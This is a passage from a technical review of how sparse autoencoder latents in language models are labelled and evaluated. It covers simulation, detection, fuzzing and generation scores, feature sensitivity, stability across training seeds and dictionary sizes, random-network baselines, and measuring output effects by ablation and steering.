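Suppose we have ten activating passages of 32 tokens each. The latent fires once in each passage, and two passages also contain a stray "stop" on which it doesn't fire. If we treat activations as on or off, the broad label marks 12 tokens, ten of them correctly, and r is 0.91. The narrow label marks only five of the ten, and its r is 0.70. The broad label does well because researchers usually run simulation mostly on text that activates the feature, where stray uses of the word are rare.

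**Detection** tests whether the label predicts which whole passages activate the feature. The test mixes active passages, ideally of every strength, with inactive ones. The label doesn't have to identify the right token, so a label that describes the topic of the passages can pass even if the feature responds to a single word. The broad label also passes, because few randomly chosen inactive passages contain "stop".

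In **fuzzing**, a scoring model is given passages with some tokens marked and uses the label to classify whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature. In the wrongly marked passages, the marks are on other tokens chosen at random. This catches a label that gives only the topic. But a label that names the right token can pass without mentioning the context in which the feature activates, because the random marks are rarely on a "stop" in the wrong context. Fuzzing can also be too hard for the scoring model. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests, the scoring model failed to recognise wrongly marked passages at all.

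In **generation** scoring, a language model writes new passages from the label, and the score measures how many of them activate the feature. Most passages written from the broad label won't activate the latent. The narrow label gets a perfect score because every passage written from it contains "don't stop", so the test doesn't show that "won't stop" also activates the latent.

| Score | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
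|---|---|---|
| Simulation (correlation) | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Detection (balanced accuracy) | about 100% | 75% |
| Fuzzing (balanced accuracy) | about 100% | 75% |
| Generation (share that activate) | about 10% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of positive cases that the scoring model accepts and the share of negative cases that it rejects. Only the generation score exposes the broad label, but it misses the fault in the narrow label, which all the other scores detect. When EleutherAI asked a model to write ten passages from each of 300 labels, a significant fraction of the labels did not yield text that activated the latent. The model that wrote the passages can also cause such a failure.

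Paulo and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. With Llama 70B and 100 passages per label, scoring 100,000 labels costs an estimated $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Writing the same labels costs about $20. At these prices, labelling the 64 million Gemma 3 latents on Neuronpedia would cost about $13,000, and scoring the labels by detection would cost about $376,000.

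### Rare features and false alarms

Detection and fuzzing tests contain a much higher proportion of activating examples than ordinary text does, which can make a label look more useful than it is. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of contexts, and we test its label on 50 active and 50 inactive ones. The label correctly predicts activation in 45 of the active contexts and wrongly predicts it in 5 of the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 90%.

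If the feature fires on 100 of 10,000 ordinary contexts, the label correctly predicts 90 of them. It also predicts firing on 10% of the other 9,900, which makes 990 false positives. Only 90 of its 1,080 positive predictions, or about 8%, are right. As with the legal latent, a label can fit most of the text that activates a feature (here 90%) and still predict poorly when the feature will fire.

According to Paulo and colleagues, a typical latent is much rarer than this, activating in less than 0.01% of contexts. At a rate of 0.01%, the same label would correctly predict 90 firings in a million contexts and falsely predict 99,990, so fewer than one in a thousand of its positive predictions would be right.

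A label can flag none of the inactive contexts in a test and still produce many false alarms on other text. Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 inactive contexts. A label that wrongly flags 3% of inactive contexts has about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 100. If the feature fires on 1% of all contexts and the label catches 90% of the firings, about three of every four positive predictions would be wrong.

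One remedy is to choose inactive passages that resemble active ones. EleutherAI tried passages that activate latents with similar directions, which should separate "stop" from "don't stop" better than random text does. But the false alarm rate on such passages is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary text, so this test can only supplement a random sample.

### Confident labels that fail

A label can pass a test on unseen text and fail on a different kind of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences from one dataset that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but the top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. This is partly because each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If a feature responded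 to the word "court", a labeller reading court judgments might write "legal text", while one reading sports reports might write "tennis". Each label would do well on unseen text from the same collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on several datasets.

The choice of text also affects which latents a labeller sees. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on 10 million tokens of web text, but only 1% never fired on a corpus closer to the dictionary's training text.

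*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) tested OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, treating each label as a claim that the neuron fires on all text that refers to a certain concept and on no other text. Even the labels to which OpenAI's method gave the highest confidence had high error rates. This test is stricter than simulation, and the "stop" example shows that a label can fail it despite a correlation above 0.9. But the test matches how people ordinarily read a label, since "legal terminology" on a dashboard has no note restricting it to the sampled passages.

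### Labellers that test their own hypotheses

In the standard procedure, the labelling model writes one label and gets no feedback on whether it is right. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-5 run experiments before it chooses a label. GPT-5 starts from the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and proposes several hypotheses. For each one, it writes a sentence that should activate the latent if the hypothesis is right, and the system measures the activation. GPT-5 then accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it or tries another sentence. It can accept more than one hypothesis, so the final label can have several parts if the latent responds to unrelated things.

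These experiments can correct a label that is too broad. The standard label for one latent in Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, was English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 to write the labels in both. They generated sentences from each label and counted a sentence as a success if it activated the latent at more than half the highest value in the latent's top passages. Averaged over four layers in each of three models, the success rate was 0.59 for SAGE and 0.30 for Neuronpedia's method. The average simulation correlations were closer, at 0.71 for SAGE and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's. SAGE therefore had its larger advantage on the score that most resembles its own procedure, which also writes sentences from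 a label and checks whether they activate the latent. The comparison covered only ten latents per layer, and SAGE's success rate varied widely. It was 97% in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B but 28% in layer 23 of Qwen3-4B.

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use activations to train the labelling model itself. They insert a latent's direction into the model's residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt, and first train the model to reproduce labels from Neuronpedia. The model then writes several candidate labels for each latent in a new set. A second model writes passages from each candidate, and the candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of those passages. Further training makes the labelling model more likely to write the highest-scoring candidate and less likely to write a plausible one that scored clearly worse. He and colleagues carry out two rounds of this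 process.

For one latent in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's first label was naval ships and their specifications, and no passage written from it succeeded. After two rounds, the label was about building and commissioning ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every passage written from it succeeded. In all six layers that He and colleagues tested, SAEExplainer's labels had a higher generation score than labels by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lead was 3 to 9 percentage points, but the scores ranged from only 27% to 58%. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, however, GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels both did better than SAEExplainer's on a measure of how well a label captures the activating inputs.

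A weakness of the training signal is that it can reward a label for listing many possible triggers, because a candidate's score depends on its single best passage. One label for a latent in Gemma 2 9B mentions the Dart programming language, two pieces of library code and the terms "Zone", "async" and "Future". A passage written from this label fits almost the whole list into one sentence and produces an activation of about 136, well above the maximum of about 81 recorded on Neuronpedia. The list therefore contains something the latent responds to strongly, but someone would have to remove the items one at a time to find out which ones matter.

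The same result shows that the strongest examples in a corpus need not be the strongest possible. A passage that nobody had collected activated the latent more than anything in Neuronpedia's records.

### Labels read from the model's own internals

Some methods need no activating passages. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ask a model what a placeholder word means, but replace the internal activation at that word with the latent's direction multiplied by a chosen number. The model then describes the direction as if it were a word. If the multiplier is too small, the answers contradict one another, and if it is too large, they are generic, such as a definition of "word".

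Kharlapenko and colleagues took 100 latents of Gemma 2B for which self-explanation and Neuronpedia's labels seemed to disagree, and judged both by hand. By a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The comparison is biased towards self-explanation because GPT-3.5, a weak model, wrote the Neuronpedia labels after seeing only a few top examples.

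The two methods also make different mistakes. One latent fires on words that begin with "Char". When asked for its meaning, the model sometimes gave definitions that fit "charity" or "charming", which don't reveal the spelling pattern. Prompting the model to repeat the placeholder word worked better. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) extends the approach by training a model to write labels from latent directions alone, including those of other models.

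*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing whole activation vectors instead of single latents. One modified copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English. A second modified copy, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into a vector. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error, but the code in the middle is text rather than a list of latent activations. In tests on three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance.

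Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that the text describes it correctly. If the verbaliser wrote "rabbit" for every legal passage and "mouse" for every recipe, the reconstructor could learn this code and reconstruct the activations as well as it would from accurate descriptions.

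Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. To keep it readable, they first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation, and later penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. This makes the verbaliser unlikely to use an arbitrary code, but what it writes can still be false. For example, it may claim that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king who isn't in it. The researchers found that the general themes were more reliable than the details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They also checked the conclusions of their case studies by other methods.

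*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes two errors in such texts: leaving out information specific to the source, and adding plausible details that the activation doesn't support. One possible cause of both is the describing model's tendency to produce likely text, so a description's fluency is weak evidence that it is accurate.

### When the feature is at fault

Sometimes the label is reasonable but the feature is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often a latent fires on text similar to its activating examples. For each latent, they gave 15 activating passages, without a label, to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for ten new passages with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

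Tian and colleagues applied this test to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. So a latent labelled "harmful requests" could have a high score and still be inactive on many harmful requests.

GPT-4.1 mini might have written poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare passages with a latent's examples without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged that 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent were indistinguishable from its examples, only slightly below the 83% for passages that did activate it. A latent might still respond to a difference that people don't notice, but a label in ordinary words would not capture that difference either.

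A detection test can easily miss this fault. The passages that don't activate the latent are usually unrelated text, so the test seldom includes one that fits the label.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million. These figures cover only latents that fired often enough to study and still responded to shortened passages. That requirement excluded 79% of the latents sampled in the largest dictionaries, so the results provide little evidence about rare latents or those that depend on long contexts.

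A score that doesn't involve a label is useful when either the label or the feature could be at fault. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) use intruder detection, in which a person or a language model sees five passages and tries to pick the one that doesn't activate a latent. The other four activate it to a similar degree, and some tokens are highlighted in each passage. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

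Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average, or 78% with the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs but were generally somewhat lower. These results suggest that many latents have a pattern that people can recognise without putting it into words. If a latent scores well on this task but its label scores badly, the problem is more likely to be the label than the latent. A method that takes less compute, measuring whether activating passages have similar embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), agreed much less well with the human scores.

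In a variation, all five passages activated the latent, but one came from a different part of its activation range. If each latent only marked the presence of one property, strong and weak examples should look alike and accuracy should be near chance, which is 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating intruder among the strongest examples 51% of the time. So for many latents, strong and weak activations occur on recognisably different text, and a one-line label usually leaves this out.

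Intruder detection shares some of the limits of the other scores. The intruders are not chosen to be near misses, and the task cannot reveal low sensitivity because the other four passages are all chosen for activating the latent.

All of these scores measure how text relates to a feature's activation. Generating new text tests the causal claim that a certain kind of input makes the feature fire, but it doesn't test what the firing causes. The scores, like the dictionary itself, would be the same if the later layers ignored the feature. Researchers have even obtained high label scores for features of untrained networks.

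A feature can be important even if its label scores low. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. The label written from its activations had a detection score of only 0.6, and a label written from its effect on the output would describe it better.

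## Checking that the feature is a stable unit

A label can predict a latent's activations well even if the latent exists in only one dictionary. Suppose two researchers train SAEs on the same layer of the same model, and only one of them gets a latent for court citations. The label may be accurate, but "the model has a feature for court citations" would be partly a claim about one SAE training run. To check for this, researchers retrain the SAE with a different random initialization or dictionary size, which shouldn't matter, and look for the latent again. They can also replace the trained network with an untrained one and see whether the labels get worse, as they should.

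### Another random seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across SAEs with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but in hundreds of dimensions two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

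By this standard, 42% of the 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model from EleutherAI, had a match in a second dictionary. In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. The share rose only slowly as more seeds were added. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each dictionary still had no match in any of the others.

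Latents that recurred in more dictionaries had better labels on average, but some latents without a partner also had good labels. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The closest available latent in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

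In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They measured the stability of each of the 16,384 latents in one dictionary by counting how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a close match. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often, and their labels were more likely to mention word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. GPT-5 could tell stable latents from unstable ones with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. The classifier in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead predicts stability from six statistics about each latent, and it transfers from one model to larger models and to another model family.

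Longer training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it. The share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Some of this instability may come from an arbitrary choice of axes, since many pairs of lines can serve equally well as axes for the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents of one run covered much the same region of activation space as those of another. A latent can therefore fail to recur even when the region it helps to describe does. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent has this cause.

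Stability also isn't enough to make a dictionary good. In the same GPT-2 layer, SAEs of the older ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed only 83% of the variance with about 62 latents active, while TopK SAEs reconstructed 89% with 64 active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, sensibly recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

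### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the latents that matter most to the model are less likely than others to recur across runs. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

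The cause is a few extremely large values, called massive activations, that language models produce at certain positions, often regardless of the text. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the activations lay along a single direction. A TopK SAE limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it can reconstruct that direction from one latent that points along it, or from several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. Each training run produces a different set. Removing one latent from the set disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important.

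Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But the share for the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

Gerasimov and colleagues had found that removing unstable latents from GPT-2 did much less damage than removing stable ones. The two results are compatible because Gerasimov's group removed random samples of each kind, and the latents that split the dominant direction among them make up only about 1% of a dictionary. A random sample will therefore include few of these latents, even though they are nearly all of what researchers find when they start with the most important latents, as they often do.

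Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B accounted for 99.96% of the variance, yet missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The other directions together held only about 0.1% of the total variance, so missing a third of that 0.1% hardly affected the overall figure.

### A dictionary of another size

Many researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's basic units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested completeness by stitching, or inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent improves the reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction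 worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it.

Their two smallest dictionaries for GPT-2 had 768 and 1,536 latents. In the larger one, 657 latents had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of these fired on "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where such latents fired, the smaller dictionary reconstructed the activations considerably worse. So some of what the larger dictionary captured was missing from the smaller one, not just represented more coarsely.

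To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 latents as a combination of about four parts from a dictionary of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

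The second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, however, so the Einstein latent contains more than its listed parts. The breakdown is still a reason not to treat a latent as a basic unit just because its label is a single word, though it doesn't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from those of scientists and Germany.

Larger dictionaries often split a broad latent into narrower ones. Sometimes the broad latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that fit its label, a fault called absorption. Paulo and Belrose cite an example from Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one latent for words starting with "L" and another for the word "lion". "Lion" fits both labels, but the first latent may not fire on it because the second one does. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one active latent can represent both features if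 the direction of the "lion" latent includes the direction for "starts with L". The label "words starting with L" then has exceptions that nobody can guess from the top examples.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, show the effect appearing and disappearing as the dictionary grows. They studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and looked for a latent that fires on every input with the prefix "a". For each of four longer prefixes, the table gives the share of inputs with that prefix on which the best candidate fired.

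| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those inputs in place of the general "a" latent, and the direction of each included part of the direction for "a". In the largest dictionary, the general latent and the specific ones were active together. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest one. In this case, at least, absorption came from setting too low a limit on the number of active latents.

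Peng and colleagues think that stable atomic features lie behind these changes. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the inputs are varied enough, increasingly large dictionaries should recover more of those directions, beginning with the most common. Their results fit this prediction fairly well. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. Principal components, the directions along which data vary most, depended far more on the text, with a median of 1% shared.

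Redundancy can also spoil the match between latents and units. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined hundreds of SAEs and weighted each latent by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input. The most dominant latents were harder to interpret than the rest and more redundant, meaning that several of them had nearly the same decoder direction. An unweighted average score hides this because it counts every latent equally. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, but in a dictionary of 16,384 they would contribute only 0.06% of the unweighted average. Comparing decoder directions would also be a first step in checking whether the three similarly labelled legal latents in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary are three separate units.

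### A network that has learned nothing

A latent could recur across seeds and sizes because of patterns in the text, regardless of what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, therefore used untrained networks as a null model, since these have learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Then they trained SAEs on the activations, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

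In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that label scores separated a trained one-layer network from a random one. As another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so that a repeated word had a different vector each time, and the scores fell almost to chance.

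The random networks in that control may get good labels because they still give each word a fairly consistent vector. An SAE can then find a latent that fires on that word, and a label such as "the word 'dashboard'" is easy to write and test. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained networks fired on a wider range of tokens, while those in randomised networks mostly fired on one or a few. An accurate label that covers passages using different words, such as "references to a dashboard interface", would therefore be better evidence of something learned than a label that names a single word.

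Seed stability separates trained from random networks more clearly. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although labels could still get high detection scores. So the two checks detect different faults, and a good label score cannot replace either.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the decoder directions were fixed at random values and the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder's rows were fixed at random values. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. These baselines scored 0.87 on label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of targeted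 edits to the model, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. They were somewhat worse at reconstruction, explaining 0.79 of the variance against 0.85.

These results cast doubt on the scores but don't show that trained SAEs learn nothing. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have turned by 37 degrees, and the encoder can adapt to it. The seed check could reveal problems that don't show up in the scores. Suppose two runs start a latent at random directions that are perpendicular to each other, and both turn it 37 degrees towards the same third direction, perpendicular to both. The similarity between the two resulting directions is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, well short of the 0.7 that counts as a match.

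Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, giving each SAE as many latents as there were features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs reconstructed about 71% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the true features and the other three designs only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. This is a reason to take more care in deciding what a rare latent represents.

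### Choosing by description length

Even a single dictionary can describe the same activation vector in two ways. For example, a dictionary in two dimensions might have three latents: legal text with the direction (1, 0), money with (0, 1), and contracts with (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of legal text and contracts, each at strength 1. It is also the sum of legal text at strength 1.6 and money at strength 0.8. Both codes reconstruct the vector exactly, using two latents each.

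The decoder only adds up directions, so it doesn't determine whether "contracts" or "money" belongs in the description. The encoder does, but another encoder trained for the same decoder could give the other answer. A label based on when a latent fires therefore depends on the encoder, and it can differ from a label based on what the latent adds to the reconstruction, which depends on the decoder.

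A penalty on strength would favour the first code, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 2.4. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction barely changed. But it isn't obvious why the network's own features should have the smallest total strength.

Description length offers a more principled rule. Imagine sending the activations to someone who has the dictionary, with a fixed amount of error allowed. The message must state which latents are active and how strongly, and unusual strengths take more bits to state than common ones. The best dictionary is the one that gives the shortest messages. For k active latents out of m, naming them takes

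log₂ [ m! / ( k! (m − k)! ) ] bits.

Naming 32 active latents takes about 330 bits with a dictionary of 16,384 latents and about 426 bits with one of 131,072, so the larger dictionary has to save 96 bits elsewhere to match the smaller one. Naming 24 latents from the larger dictionary takes only about 329 bits. If those 24 could replace 32 from the smaller dictionary, naming would take about the same number of bits with either, and the larger dictionary would give a shorter message overall because the message would include eight fewer strengths.

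The result depends on the code that sender and receiver agree on. The three colours and three shapes in the earlier example can be described by six separate entries or by nine combinations. Picking "red circle" from the nine combinations takes log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits, while picking any two of the six entries takes 3.9 bits. But if the code assumes that every input has exactly one colour and one shape, the six entries also take only 3.2 bits, and their total is lower once the bits needed to send the dictionary are included.

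Description length, like the SAE's own loss, does not measure what later layers do with the activations, so it cannot show that the network uses the units in the dictionary with the shortest description.

### Artefacts, or maps at different scales

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE latents are a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. A sceptic could go further and say that latents are artefacts, because if changing the seed changes the unit, the label describes the SAE rather than the model. A defender could reply that a dictionary with "Einstein" and another with "scientist" and "Germany" can both be correct, just as two maps of the same county at different scales can.

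The comparison with maps helps the defender only if the dictionaries agree where they overlap. Two maps can differ in detail, but if only one shows a bridge at a given spot, and both are detailed enough to include bridges, at least one is wrong. Two dictionaries agree if the latents of one can be predicted from those of the other. The Einstein latent partly passes this test, and so do the unstable latents in GPT-2, because they cover similar regions across runs. Many dictionaries may therefore describe the same thing in different ways.

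Agreement of this kind doesn't settle the question, though, because any set of axes for a plane can be translated into any other, including axes that would be useless to label. A better test would be to change the activations along different directions within the plane and measure the effect on later layers. If movement along one line affects those layers and movement at right angles to it does not, the dictionary that contains that line is right, and the rotated axes in other dictionaries are artefacts. If the effect depends on the position in the plane as a whole, as it might for the circle of weekdays, the plane is the unit, and no single axis should have its own label.

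Another test follows from Peng and colleagues' theory. If stable atoms exist, larger dictionaries with enough active latents should contain fewer mixtures like Einstein, and the directions of related latents should overlap less. Among the latents for prefixes beginning with "a", the median similarity fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 latents to 0.008 in one of about 131,000, which fits the theory. Finding the same trend in the residual streams of trained language models, but not in untrained ones, would be strong evidence against the sceptic. If mixtures kept appearing at every dictionary size, whatever the limit on active latents, it would be hard to maintain that one list of units underlies all the dictionaries.

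For now, if a latent recurs in nearly every run and is missing from the untrained network, we can reasonably read its label as "the model has a direction that responds to court citations". If a latent appears in only one run, its label should include the name of the dictionary or describe the region that the runs have in common.

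## Measuring what the feature does to the output

A latent can recur in every training run, fire exactly where its label predicts, and still make no difference to what the model writes. To explain why a model wrote "jurors" rather than "spectators", researchers have to find out how the latent's firing affects the output. They have four ways to do this: reading which words the latent's decoder direction promotes, removing the latent, amplifying it, and tracing the weights that lead into and out of it.

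### Four procedures

Reading the words a latent promotes takes the least computation, because it doesn't require any text or running the model. But this estimate ignores the layers between the latent and the output, so it can only be checked by running the model.

In ablation, researchers take an input on which the latent has activation z, subtract the latent's contribution from the activation vector x, and let the later layers run as usual. If d is the latent's decoder direction, they replace x with

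x − zd.

The change in the output is the difference the latent made on that input. How to measure that change depends on the question. Suppose the logits of "jurors" and "spectators" are 6 and 4, and ablation lowers "jurors" to 4.5. If "spectators" stays at 4, the lead of "jurors" falls from 2 to 0.5, so the latent accounts for most of the preference for "jurors". If "spectators" also falls, to 2.5, the lead is still 2, so the latent affects both words but doesn't explain the preference.

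Steering replaces x with x + sd, where the researcher chooses the strength s. This shows how the latent's direction can change the output, even on text where the latent would normally be inactive. It doesn't show that the latent has this effect without steering.

Tracing weights means multiplying the latent's encoder row and decoder column by the weights of other parts of the network, to see which parts could affect the latent and which the latent could affect. Ablation can then test whether these possible effects occur on real text. Of the four procedures, only ablation and steering intervene on the latent, as Woodward's account of explanation requires.

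### Writing a label from effects

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, used two methods to label features by their effects on the output. The first gives a language model the words that the feature's direction promotes and suppresses most. The second amplifies the feature on 32 random passages and gives the language model the tokens whose logits change most on average.

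One of their features fires on text about competition in business and finance, but amplifying it promotes the concept of war. The two labels might be:

- Input label: "competition between businesses".
- Output label: "makes words about war more likely".

Either label alone would be misleading. Someone searching for military content by the output label would find business news, and someone amplifying the feature to get business prose would get talk of war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine the two labels, saying that the feature promotes "war" in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Two predictions follow from the combined label but not from either half alone. After "The two supermarkets are locked in a price", ablating the feature should make "war" less likely. After "The treaty ended the", where the topic is a real war, the feature should be inactive, so ablating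 it should change nothing.

To test labels against effects, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a model write short texts while they amplified the labelled feature, and then while they amplified each of two random features. They gave GPT-4o mini the label and the three sets of texts and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, it picked the right set 49% of the time when the labels were written from activating passages, as is usual, and about 55 to 57% of the time when they were written from the latents' effects.

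Guessing would succeed a third of the time, so these figures overstate how often both kinds of label were useful. If a share p of the labels were useful and GPT-4o mini guessed on the rest, the success rate would be p + (1 − p)/3. A rate of 49% then means that only about a quarter of the input labels were useful, and the output labels' rates mean that about a third of the output labels were. Some failures may be due to the judge, or to steered texts that had no recognisable theme. Input labels were better than output labels at predicting which sentences activate a feature, and labels based on both kinds of evidence did best on both tests.

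### Promoted words that the model doesn't produce

The list of promoted words on a dashboard is a poor guide to many latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) computed two scores for each of 100 random latents from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The input score is the share of a latent's strongest activating tokens that are among its 20 most promoted words. For the output score, they greatly amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how likely the model became to produce one of the promoted words.

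Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. About 60% of all latents had an output score below 0.01, which means that even extreme amplification gave the most likely promoted word a probability of only about 1%.

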